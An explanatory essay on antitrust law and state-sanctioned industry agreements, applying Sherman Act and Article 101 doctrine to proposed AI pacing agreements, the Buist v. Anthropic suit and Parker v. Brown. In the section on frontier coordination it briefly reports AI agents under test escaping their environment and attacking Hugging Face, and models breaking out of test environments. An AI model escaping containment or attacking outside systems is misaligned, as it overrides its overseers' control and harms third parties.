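# Antitrust immunity for industry agreements given state sanction

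## Cartels, immunity and agreements extended by government

Competition law (which Americans call antitrust law) forbids cartels, which are agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide markets. In the United States, people who make such agreements can go to prison. Some cartel agreements are nevertheless exempt because a government has adopted them, supervises them or has imposed them on a whole industry. The two best-known exemptions are the American state-action doctrine, which began with the Supreme Court's decision in Parker v. Brown (1943), and the European exemption for collective labour agreements, which began with the Court of Justice's judgment in Albany (1999).

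These doctrines have mattered to the AI industry since September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level, to slow down together. An agreement between frontier developers to slow, pause or set conditions on the development or release of more capable models is called a pacing agreement. Amodei conceded that some of the coordination would need government support, possibly including "waivers of antitrust restrictions". Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies thinking of joining in, traces that phrase to a footnote in his essay. By October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Can a government shield a safety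 code that frontier developers have written together from cartel law by adopting it, supervising it or extending it to developers that never signed? If so, how can officials keep the code from being used as cover for collusion on price and output?

### Why competitors may not agree

Suppose five firms make all the gas heaters in a country. If one of them raises its price or lets its designs grow old, it loses customers to the other four. An agreement among the firms removes that pressure, even if it doesn't mention price. If they agree to make fewer heaters, buyers will bid up the price of those that remain, and if they agree to hold back new models, they can go on selling the old ones. *Competition Counts*, a guide from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), lists the harms as higher prices, lower quality, and fewer goods or services. Elsewhere the FTC adds less innovation, the harm most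 relevant to an industry that sells new capabilities.

Suppose four of the five makers sign a safety code with two clauses. The testing clause bars signatories from selling a new model until a laboratory has checked it for gas leaks over twelve months. The surcharge clause requires each signatory to add $50 to the price of every heater to pay for the tests. The fifth firm, Hallam, refuses to sign because it thinks three months of testing is enough and wants to set its own prices. The code may well save lives, but it also delays every new model from four of the country's five makers and raises their prices by the same amount.

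### Section 1 and Article 101

In the United States, the four firms' legal risk comes from Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890. The section, codified at *15 USC 1*, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" among the states or with foreign nations. A violation is a felony, with a fine of up to $100 million for a corporation and, for an individual, a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. The Supreme Court decided long ago, as an FTC guide explains, that only unreasonable restraints are illegal. Read literally, the section would also ban many harmless contracts, since even forming a partnership restrains trade in some sense. Judges have two ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

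Under the per se rule, courts condemn certain agreements without considering their justification. The standard examples are price fixing, market division and bid rigging, and Holland & Knight adds agreements whose sole purpose is to restrict output. Once the landlord who bought the heaters proves that four makers agreed on the surcharge, the makers lose, and the court will not consider evidence that $50 was a fair price for the tests or that the tests prevented explosions.

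The rule of reason weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its competitive benefits. The FTC describes a flexible inquiry into what kind of agreement the firms made, what damage it could do, and whether they reasonably needed it to obtain the benefits they claim. Industry codes often come under this test. The FTC accepts that professional associations may adopt reasonable ethical codes to protect the public, yet it challenged a store planners' association over a mandatory code that barred members from offering free or discounted design work. The heater makers' testing clause has a much better chance under this test than the surcharge. The landlord's lawyers, however, would call a twelve-month delay a limit on output and ask for the per se rule instead, and the choice between the two rules often settles the case.

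Even under the rule of reason, the four firms face a difficulty because only benefits to competition count. Giving buyers reliable information about leaks would count if it led makers to compete harder on safety, but a reduction in deaths may not count by itself. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a business lobby's survey of opinion on AI safety cooperation, argued that weighing competitive harm against other kinds of benefit is "beyond the remit and expertise of the agencies".

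Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between undertakings (businesses) that may affect trade between member states and that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include price fixing and agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which comes close to describing a collective delay of new models. Article 101(2) makes such agreements void, so the signatories could not enforce the heater code against one another.

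Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions. It must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose only restrictions indispensable to that benefit, and not allow the firms to eliminate competition in a substantial part of the products. Safer heaters might count as technical progress. The surcharge would probably fail on indispensability, since each firm could recover the cost of testing in its own way. Because four of the five makers are in the code, meeting the last condition would take considerable evidence of how hard they still compete with one another.

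*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) treats Article 101 as the counterpart of Section 1, and notes that it applies to foreign companies with activities or customers in the EU, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Immunity granted by the American government therefore does not protect the same firms from EU law.

### Who can sue

In the United States, many parties can bring antitrust suits. The FTC and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ) both enforce the federal antitrust laws, though only the DOJ can obtain criminal penalties. Under the U.S. Code, state attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents and recover three times the residents' loss.

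Under the U.S. Code, anyone whom a violation has injured in business or property may also sue for threefold damages, the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. The claim lapses after four years. If the landlord bought 1,000 heaters and overpaid $50 on each, the loss is $50,000 and the award $150,000, plus costs and the fee. Congress meant treble damages to encourage private suits. The FTC explains in a paper on private enforcement that they give private parties an adequate economic incentive to take on costly antitrust litigation. They evidently work, since businesses and individuals seeking damages bring most antitrust suits. Private plaintiffs can also ask a court to order the firms to stop. A promise of leniency from the two federal agencies would thus leave the heater makers open to suits from private plaintiffs, who are the most likely to sue.

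### Five protections that go by the name of waiver

In this debate, "waiver" can refer to at least five different arrangements. Some would end the landlord's suit, while others would hardly affect it. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing avenues already give companies widely different degrees of protection and oversight.

Immunity from the statute means that the prohibition does not apply to the conduct at all. Under state-action immunity, federal antitrust law does not apply to a state's own regulation, or to private conduct that a state has clearly authorised and actively supervises. The Albany exemption is also an immunity, despite its name, because collective agreements between employers and workers on working conditions fall entirely outside Article 101. Immunity blocks claims by agencies and private plaintiffs alike, so it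 would defeat the landlord's claim. However, usually nobody certifies it in advance. The heater makers would assert it after the landlord had sued, and a judge would then decide whether the government had done enough. If the judge decided that it had not, they would owe treble damages for the years in which they had assumed they were immune.

An exemption is a statute in which the legislature takes some activity out of cartel law. It binds agencies and courts, and it bars private suits as far as its wording goes. The Congressional Research Service's list of antitrust statutes includes the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which concerns insurance, and the Soft Drink Interbrand Competition Act. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt to exempt AI as well. Congress can also limit the protection it grants. Holland & Knight reads the National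 Cooperative Research and Production Act as giving joint research only partial protection. Claims under state antitrust laws survive a federal exemption unless Congress overrides them too.

With individual approval, an authority examines a single agreement and permits it, often on conditions. Until 2004 the European Commission applied Article 101(3) this way: firms notified it of an agreement, and it could exempt that agreement from the prohibition. Approval binds the authority that gives it, but whether it also blocks the landlord's suit depends on the statute. The suit fails if the legislature has exempted approved agreements, but goes ahead if an official approved the heater code in good faith without any such power.

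A defence raised in court can defeat one lawsuit, but it leaves the prohibition in place. The third paragraph of Article 101 largely works this way today. Willkie, an international law firm, explains that an agreement can qualify automatically, under a "block exemption regulation" covering its type, or after an individual assessment. If an agreement outside the block exemptions is disputed, the firms must prove that it meets the paragraph's four conditions. The justification stage of the American rule of reason has much the same effect in practice. A defence does not prevent a suit, so the firms pay for the trial even when they win. It also binds only the parties to the case, so another buyer may sue with better evidence.

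Agency guidance states how an agency intends to use its own discretion. It can be general, or it can answer a single applicant, as Department of Justice (DOJ) business review letters and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) advisory opinions do. At most it binds the agency that issued it. A lawyers' analysis on the legal commentary site Mondaq notes that an agency cannot create a new statutory exemption by interpretation, and that although a judge in a private case may find guidance persuasive, aggressive private litigants may still sue. Agencies can also withdraw guidance easily. In December 2024 the DOJ and FTC withdrew their *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000), which had been in place for more than twenty years. In May 2026 the American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group that favours enforcement, was still advising on what any replacement should keep (AAI 2026).

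Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted wanted no exemption but saw some use in guidance. One preferred guidance partly because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can fix a statute. That flexibility is sensible from a policymaker's perspective, but a heater maker deciding whether to sign the code would see it as a drawback, since the landlord has four years to sue and the agency may have changed its position by then.

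### Extension

An extension is a government act that makes a private agreement binding on firms or workers who did not sign it. Governments have a motive to extend agreements because non-signatories can undermine them. Suppose four heater makers sign a code and a fifth, Hallam, does not. Hallam brings its new models to market nine months sooner and charges no surcharge, so it takes the others' customers, and they soon doubt that signing was worthwhile. A minister could then extend the code by ordering every heater maker in the country to follow it.

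Under cartel law, whether the order protects the signatories depends on which of the five protections, if any, comes with it. The signatories wrote the code, including the surcharge, before any official had looked at it, and the landlord will argue that the minister merely approved a cartel. An order that takes effect in June may not cover the heaters that the landlord bought in March, when the four firms were acting on their agreement alone.

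Whether the order lawfully binds Hallam depends on different law, namely what powers the legislature gave the minister, what procedure she followed, and how far she may let four firms write the rules for a fifth that competes with them. Hallam's grievance also differs from the landlord's. The landlord paid too much, whereas Hallam loses the advantage of quicker testing to a rule that its rivals drafted, perhaps with their own unsold stock in mind. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, voiced this kind of suspicion about AI in September 2026 when he said that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning a way for established firms to keep challengers out. There has been little American guidance on this point. The 2000 guidelines did not cover the effects of a collaboration on rivals outside it, and the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission warned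 only that such effects might prompt enforcement.

Whether the code is immune from antitrust law and whether it binds Hallam can have different answers. If a statute exempts the code but gives the minister no power to extend it, the four signatories are protected from antitrust claims and Hallam can keep selling heaters after three months of tests. If the minister does have that power, but no statute exempts the surcharge and no official ever reviewed the figure, Hallam may have to obey the order while the landlord's claim against the other four goes to trial.

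## Whether a safety agreement between AI developers counts as a cartel

No court has yet ruled on whether a pacing agreement breaks Section 1. The answer will depend mostly on what the developers promise one another. Companies that agree to tell each other about accidents can still build and sell whatever they like, but if they agree to stop training new models, they give up part of the competition between them, whatever their reasons. A safety code could contain both promises, so a lawyer would have to review it clause by clause, as with the heater makers' testing and surcharge clauses.

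### From incident reports to a joint pause

Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, has written several analyses of the problem. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways developers could work together, including incident sharing, joint testing, technical standards and a pause in development.

Sharing incident reports carries the least antitrust risk. A report that a model broke out of its test environment helps rivals guard against the same failure without affecting their commercial decisions. The danger is that companies might also share commercial information, such as a launch date or a price. In 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit with a voluntary information-sharing arrangement, though Felstead found very few public details of how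 the arrangement works.

Joint testing is a little riskier, because testers see the product. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, but only on models they had already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may explain the restriction. Testing unreleased models would find faults before the public encountered them, but it would also show each company what its rival was about to sell.

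Common evaluation standards usually come under the rule of reason, and developers can defend them well as long as each company decides for itself how to respond to a bad score. Standards are most likely to harm firms that did not write them. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with their own recruits to keep plastic conduit out of the National Electrical Code, a safety code that many American governments write into law. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as lobbying immune from antitrust law. A developer of openly downloadable models could bring a similar complaint if its closed competitors designed a test that such models were bound to fail.

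Conditions on release are harder to defend. If developers promise one another not to sell a model until it has passed an agreed test, they delay new products, as the heater makers did. They can argue that a model goes on sale as soon as it passes, and that buyers learn something about the model from the test. They could make neither argument for a fixed waiting period that applied even to models that had passed.

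A joint pause carries the greatest antitrust risk, and a joint limit on compute (the computing power used to train and run models) comes close. A compute limit caps an input rather than the product, but cartels are known to hold down output by limiting capacity. The limit would also reduce what developers spend on chips and data centres, so their suppliers might sue them as a cartel of buyers.

OpenAI's charter has for years included a promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead argues that a decision merely to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own choice, which Section 1 does not reach. But the rival would presumably have to consent to being helped, and the charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements. Once the two companies had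 signed one, a court might see it as a restriction of output. Felstead doubts that OpenAI will ever use the clause, since the charter does not define which projects qualify.

### How a coordinated pause would work

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published what Felstead calls the most developed proposal for a pause. In their scheme, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the dangerous capability has been investigated and reduced and the models meet the scheme's safety thresholds.

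Suppose that developer A's new model fails a test of hacking ability on 1 March. Developers B and C have models of about the same power that have failed no tests. They stop work that week and start again in June, when A has found a way to contain the problem. B's customers have waited three months for a better model because of a fault in A's. The scheme should work this way, since B's model may well have the same undiscovered fault, but the delay also makes the scheme hard to defend under cartel law.

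Alaga and Schuett describe several versions of a pause that differ in who commits to what. In the loosest, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, sees little legal risk in this version because Section 1 requires an agreement and this version doesn't involve one. It also has little benefit. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation it thinks is missing.

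In a stricter version, the developers sign a pausing agreement with one another. Felstead thinks this risks condemnation under the per se rule as a naked restriction of output, meaning one that serves no legitimate joint venture.

In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses, and no developer signs anything with a competitor. Felstead finds this more defensible but not safe, because one company's failed test still holds back another company's product. American courts call this structure a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. For example, a manufacturer may sign separate contracts with several retailers, each of which agrees only because it knows that the others have agreed too. The courts look for that understanding among the competitors, and a developer would hardly accept an outside auditor's power to stop its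 work unless it knew that its rivals had accepted it too.

The last version is a legal requirement to test and pause. Felstead calls a statute the cleanest solution, since a company obeying the law is clearly not conspiring with its competitors, but he also thinks it is the least likely to come soon.

### Why an effective pause proves an agreement

Every developer in a pause has a reason to cheat, because one that secretly continues while the others stop may end up with the best model in the world. Anthropic's conditions for a pause reflect this. It wants several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others have stopped. It also says a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

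Members of a price-fixing cartel, like developers who agree to a pause, each gain by quietly breaking the agreement, so they need a way to detect and punish cheating. Plaintiffs usually struggle to prove a cartel because its members hide these arrangements. Developers who wanted a pause to hold would write them down. As Felstead points out, the commitments, the duty to notify, the verification and the consequences for defectors would all establish that an agreement existed and what its terms were. The developers could weaken that evidence by loosening the arrangement, but each would then have less reason to believe that the others had stopped.

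A plaintiff may not need a written agreement to bring a cartel claim. Under Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the complaint must contain facts, beyond similar behavior, that plausibly suggest competitors agreed. One such fact is that a company did something that made no commercial sense unless it expected its rivals to do the same. AI developers and their employees have made statements that would support this argument. Besides Anthropic's remark about the front-runner, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement in July 2026 that referred to the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If all of these companies slowed down in the same month, a plaintiff would quote both statements and argue that only an agreement could explain it.

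A developer accused of agreeing with competitors to slow down has a good answer if it can point to its own reason for doing so. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Holland & Knight recounts that OpenAI then paused some of its training and slowed other work. Losing control of its own software is enough to explain that response without a promise from competitors.

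### The case that a pause restricts output

Felstead sets out the argument against a pause as follows. Agreements between competitors to limit the production, development or availability of a product are restrictions of output. In NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn such agreements under the per se rule because they are very likely to harm competition. A coordinated pause is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. If a court accepts that description, the developers cannot offer a justification for the pause.

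A safety agreement can harm customers even if no price changes. Suppose competition would have brought subscribers a better model in January for the same $20 a month, but an agreement delays it until July. Subscribers will have paid $120 for six months of a worse product.

Developers could reply that nobody is selling less, since existing models stay on the market and customers can use them as much as before. Only the rate of improvement falls, and it isn't obvious that "output" in the old cases covers this. Courts also reserve the per se rule for practices whose effects they know well from experience, and they have no experience of a safety pause in AI. Holland & Knight, however, offers plaintiffs two ways to describe a pause, as an agreement to restrict output or an agreement to slow innovation. A court that rejected the first description could still condemn the pause under the rule of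 reason using the second.

NCAA gives the developers some support, though not much. The Court declined to apply the per se rule to a limit on televised college football games because college teams must agree on some rules to have a sport to sell, but it still struck the limit down under the rule of reason. Frontier developers can't easily make the same argument, since each can build and sell a model without the others.

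### The safety defence

If the developers persuaded a court to use the rule of reason, they would want to argue that the pause prevents disasters. Engineers tried a similar argument in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to bid against one another on price, which the society said would lead to cheap and careless engineering and endanger public health and safety. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided in 1890 that competition serves the public, and a defendant could not ask a court to decide otherwise for one profession.

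The Court did not forbid ethical codes. It accepted that professional rules may help competition, for instance by preventing deception, and that courts may weigh them on that basis. Developers could therefore defend a shared test that lets customers compare models for safety. But the usual argument for pacing AI development is about the dangers of competition itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives, can make the risks of AI more acute. This resembles the engineers' argument that competition would endanger public safety, which the Court rejected.

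Felstead considers the reply that the dangers of frontier AI are catastrophic and diffuse, and fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. The engineers' clients had some reason to care about quality, since they would own the building, but someone who pays for a chatbot has almost no reason to pay extra for one that is less likely to help a stranger attack a hospital's computers. If buyers won't pay for that kind of safety, competition won't produce it, and the assumption behind Professional Engineers looks weaker. Felstead thinks a court might therefore treat monitored pauses, triggered by failed tests, more charitably.

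I don't expect the reply to succeed on its own. A bridge collapse can kill people who never hired the engineer, and the society had cited the public's safety as well as its clients'. The difference between a bridge collapse and an AI catastrophe is enormous, but it is one of scale, and it supports a law against dangerous models at least as well as it supports a private agreement. Felstead thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry. He adds that a company's chief lawyer has to worry about more than the final judgment, because even a successful defence could take years.

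### The same agreement under Article 101

European law has more room for the developers' argument, but its text is worse for them. Article 101(1) explicitly mentions "technical development", so a court would not have to stretch the word "output" to cover a pause. The European Commission enforced this part of the rule in 2021, when it fined BMW and the Volkswagen group about €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, even though the companies had not fixed car prices.

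EU law could permit a safety agreement under the exemption in Article 101(3). In its 1999 CECED decision, the Commission allowed makers of washing machines to agree to stop producing and importing their least efficient models. It counted lower pollution as a benefit and thought the gain to society would be enough even if individual buyers gained nothing. Its 2023 guidelines are stricter and count a benefit to society only if the people who enjoy it substantially overlap with the buyers in the market. Chatbot users would certainly be among the victims of an AI catastrophe, so developers could meet that condition more easily than most industries.

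The developers would have more trouble with proof. A washing machine's electricity use can be measured, but nobody can measure how much a six-month pause reduces the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. The developers would also have to show that the pause was indispensable and left real competition among them, which is difficult if the agreement covers every company at the frontier, as an effective pause should. American developers could not avoid these questions by signing in California, because Article 101 reaches foreign companies with European customers.

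The EU's AI Act carries less antitrust risk than a safety agreement between developers, but it aims for less. It requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report on them. Felstead notes that such duties raise the minimum standard for everyone in a coordinated way. Each developer deals with the regulator and needs no promise from a rival.

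### The request for a waiver

The central sentence of Amodei's essay, published on 12 September 2026, is "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and it is unclear whether "we" means Anthropic or the whole industry. On antitrust, he wrote that it would help if the US government mediated discussions between the companies "or at least enable[d]" them. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he said the government need not take part, but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

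Read closely, the request is for permission to talk. Miller takes it to cover discussion of joint limits on the pace of development, which is a broader subject but still only discussion. A waiver in those words would protect the exchange of incident reports, and perhaps a meeting at which executives considered a pause. Any deal they reached there would need protection as well. Amodei's essay describes regulation of all American frontier companies as the most effective method of pacing because it also covers those unwilling to cooperate, which suggests he saw the limits of voluntary agreement.

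Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably on the same day. Altman went further than Amodei on the law. He welcomed federal safety requirements, but Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI could begin without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. He may be right about some of the work, because companies can share accident reports and publish their own test results under present law. But it was an odd thing to put in writing about an agreement on pace, because it shows that OpenAI had considered the legal obstacle and meant to proceed.

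People who agree on little else have opposed the request. President Trump has rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". Ferguson, the FTC chairman who spoke of moat-digging, does not oppose all cooperation between competitors, since he dissented when the agency withdrew its collaboration guidelines in 2024. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in a liberal magazine, but they also propose a way to structure safety talks until they see real leadership in Washington.

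The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies under burdens that only rich incumbents can meet, and that open-source models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. It also questions the independence of the evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside AI companies, and reports that Anthropic is paying one of them, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These points do not show that Amodei's fears are insincere, but they are relevant to the mutual auditor, which would have the power to stop a competitor's product while depending on fees from the companies it audits.

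Felstead supports a legal route for safety cooperation but shares part of this suspicion. He rejects a general exemption for AI companies and wants a narrow mechanism, with conditions that keep companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent every other paying subscriber in the country. Their complaint, Buist v. Anthropic, alleges that the four companies violated Section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, which reduced the value of the subscriptions. The plaintiffs ask for treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

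Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on press reports and executives' public statements. It contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The confirmation came from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief. The day after Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, Lehane said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

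The plaintiffs also use the request for a waiver as evidence. They point out that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency has compelled the companies to do anything. They argue that the companies showed they knew they were coordinating when they asked for a waiver, and showed intent when they went ahead without one. Any industry that seeks permission therefore risks having its request cited in a later complaint. The plaintiffs say they object to the companies acting before anyone has granted an exemption, not to their asking Congress or an agency for regulation or even for an exemption.

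The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, or that a company may not slow down on its own. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they call the agreement a "shortcut" that replaces individual accountability with collective restraint. They argue that antitrust law does "not permit competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This is the rule from *Professional Engineers*, and their use of it suggests that they expect the companies to defend the agreement on safety grounds.

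On these accounts, the complaint is weakest on what the companies agreed to do. A company can endorse an essay without promising to do what it recommends. The public statements don't specify which training runs would stop, for how long, or what would happen to a company that carried on. Miller writes that the rivals endorsed "variations" of Amodei's idea, and the defendants will argue that people who endorse different variations have not agreed on anything. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work is more dangerous for them, because that work must have had some subject. If the subject was accident reports and test methods, the risk is low. Documents and testimony would show whether the companies also discussed the pace of development.

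The plaintiffs would also have to prove that the agreement slowed the models' improvement and show what the lost improvement was worth to a subscriber. If they did, even a loss of $1 a month per subscriber would total $120 million over a year for ten million subscribers, or $360 million after trebling.

So far the court has dealt with procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 27 October that the plaintiffs had urged the judge to refuse. By 16 November the judge had denied the company's request to separate, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). No ruling had emerged by then on whether the public statements amount to an agreement, or on which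 of the two American tests applies.

Amodei's second essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken towards them. A company that lobbies for a law and changes its own conduct in the meantime runs far less risk under Section 1 than one that makes a deal with its rivals.

The same developers now face a suit with the opposite aim. Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, have asked a state court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law and allege dangers to public health and to people's computer systems. If the judge ordered a halt, the companies would be obeying a court,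 and subscribers would struggle to call that a conspiracy. If the five companies instead settled together by promising the same slowdown, they would again have an agreement with one another, and subscribers could ask whether the judge had done more than sign it.

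## Parker v. Brown and the state's own acts

In Parker v. Brown, the case behind state-action immunity, the Supreme Court had to decide whether California had made a rule of its own or merely approved a cartel agreement among its raisin growers. Chief Justice Stone (1943) wrote in *Parker v. Brown* that one district of the state grew almost all the raisins Americans ate and nearly half the world's crop. The price had reached $235 a ton in 1921, and growers planted far more vines than the market could support. In most years after that, a ton sold for between $40 and $60, and growers and packers carried 30 to 50% of each crop over to the next year. University of California studies put the cost of growing a ton of Thompson Seedless raisins at about $50 on a good farm and $72 on an ordinary one.

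Growers had tried to hold back supply through cooperatives, but independent farmers and shippers repeatedly undercut them, as Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) recount in the casebook *American Constitutionalism*. An independent farmer could sell his whole crop at a price raised by other growers' restraint. The California Agricultural Prorate Act of 1933 removed that advantage by letting the state bind every grower in a district.

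### How California limited the raisin crop

The Act gave the main decisions to a nine-member commission. The state's Director of Agriculture sat on it by virtue of his office, and the governor appointed the other eight, subject to state senate confirmation.

Ten growers could petition for a marketing plan for their crop and district. After a public hearing, the commission could grant the petition only if it found that a plan would prevent waste and conserve the state's agricultural wealth without allowing growers unreasonable profits. The growers then nominated candidates for a programme committee. The Director chose the members from these nominees, with the commission's approval, and could add up to two packers or handlers. The committee, made up mostly of growers' nominees, drafted the programme. The commission then held another public hearing and could approve the draft as it stood or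 rewrite it first.

The growers voted last. The programme needed the consent of 65% of the growers in the district, who together had to own 51% of the land under the crop. If they consented, the Director had to declare the programme in force, so up to 35% of growers could vote against it and still have to obey it.

A grower who sold raisins without authority committed a misdemeanour, which carried a fine and imprisonment. So did a packer who received them or had them on his premises, and anyone who helped. Each infraction was a separate offence and also carried a civil liability of $500.

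The programme for the 1940 crop took effect on 7 September that year. Growers had to deliver all the raisins they wanted to market to the committee's receiving stations for grading. Inferior raisins, which were unfit for people to eat, could go only into by-products and similar uses. At least 20% of the remaining crop, including everything substandard, went into a "surplus pool" and could be used only in the same ways. Another 50% went into a "stabilization pool", which the committee sold in whatever way it thought would keep the market steady, normally at no less than the going price. The grower could sell the last 30%, his "free tonnage", through ordinary channels after buying a certificate for $2.50 a ton.

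The committee paid growers advances of $25 to $27.50 a ton for raisins in the surplus pool and $50 to $55 a ton for those in the stabilization pool. The price to growers had been $45 a ton before the season, and it rose to $55 or more as soon as the programme began. A grower with 100 tons of standard raisins would receive at least $500 for the 20 surplus tons, $2,500 for the 50 stabilization tons and $1,575 for the 30 free tons after paying for certificates. The total of $4,575 is slightly more than the $4,500 he would have made by selling all 100 tons at the old price, which helps explain why most growers might vote for such a programme.

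### What Brown wanted to do

Porter Brown grew raisins in Fresno County and was also a packer, who bought other growers' raisins, processed them and shipped them out of state. His 1940 crop was 200 tons, and the programme let him sell at most 60 of them freely. He had already contracted to sell 762½ tons, and without the programme he expected to sell 3,000 tons at $60 a ton. To fill his orders he had to buy from other growers, who could now offer him only 30% of their crop and wanted at least $55 a ton instead of $45. If he still sold at $60, his margin before processing costs would fall from $15 a ton to $5 or less. He could be prosecuted for buying outside the programme.

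Brown sued William Parker, the Director of Agriculture, and the other officials who ran the programme. A three-judge federal court held that the programme unlawfully burdened interstate trade and ordered the officials not to enforce it against him. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, he had sold all but twelve tons of his 1940 crop under the protection of that order.

The Sherman Act became an issue late in the case. Justice Stevens recounts this history in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cantor v. Detroit Edison Co.* (1976). Brown had not argued in the trial court that the officials violated the Act. But in April 1942 the Supreme Court held in another case that a state is a "person" that may sue for treble damages under the Act, which raised the question whether a state could also be a defendant. Two weeks later, after hearing argument in Brown's case, the justices ordered a second argument on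 whether the Sherman Act or any other federal statute invalidated the programme.

The justices also invited the federal government, which had supported the programme, to give its view. Department of Agriculture officials had helped draft the programme, and a federal lender, the Commodity Credit Corporation, had lent $5,146,000 against 109,000 tons of the pooled raisins on condition that California adopt it. The Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, nevertheless argued that the programme conflicted with the policy of the Sherman Act.

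### Why the Sherman Act did not apply

The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for California in January 1943. Stone assumed that the growers would have broken the law if they had set up the same programme by private agreement, and that Congress could forbid states to run programmes like this one. The only remaining question was whether Congress had done so in the Sherman Act of 1890.

Stone found no sign in the text that Congress meant the Sherman Act to restrain a state's own acts. The Act applies to "persons", including corporations, and does not mention states as such. The word "person" could not settle the matter, since the Court had just decided that it covered a state as plaintiff and had earlier decided that it did not cover the United States. Stone therefore also looked at the Act's purpose and history. The bill's sponsor had told Congress that it prevented only "business combinations".

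Stone relied on federalism to exempt the state's own acts from the Sherman Act, although the Act forbids every combination in restraint of trade and makes no exception for states. Under the Constitution the states are sovereign, except where the Constitution allows Congress to reduce their authority. If a statute does not state a purpose to cancel a state's control over its own officers, that purpose is therefore "not lightly to be attributed to Congress".

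This reasoning protects only what the state itself has done, so Stone still had to decide whether the programme was California's own act. He concluded that it "derived its authority and its efficacy from the legislative command of the state". California had created the machinery, adopted the programme through its commission, and enforced it through its criminal law. Stone wrote that the state "as sovereign, imposed the restraint as an act of government".

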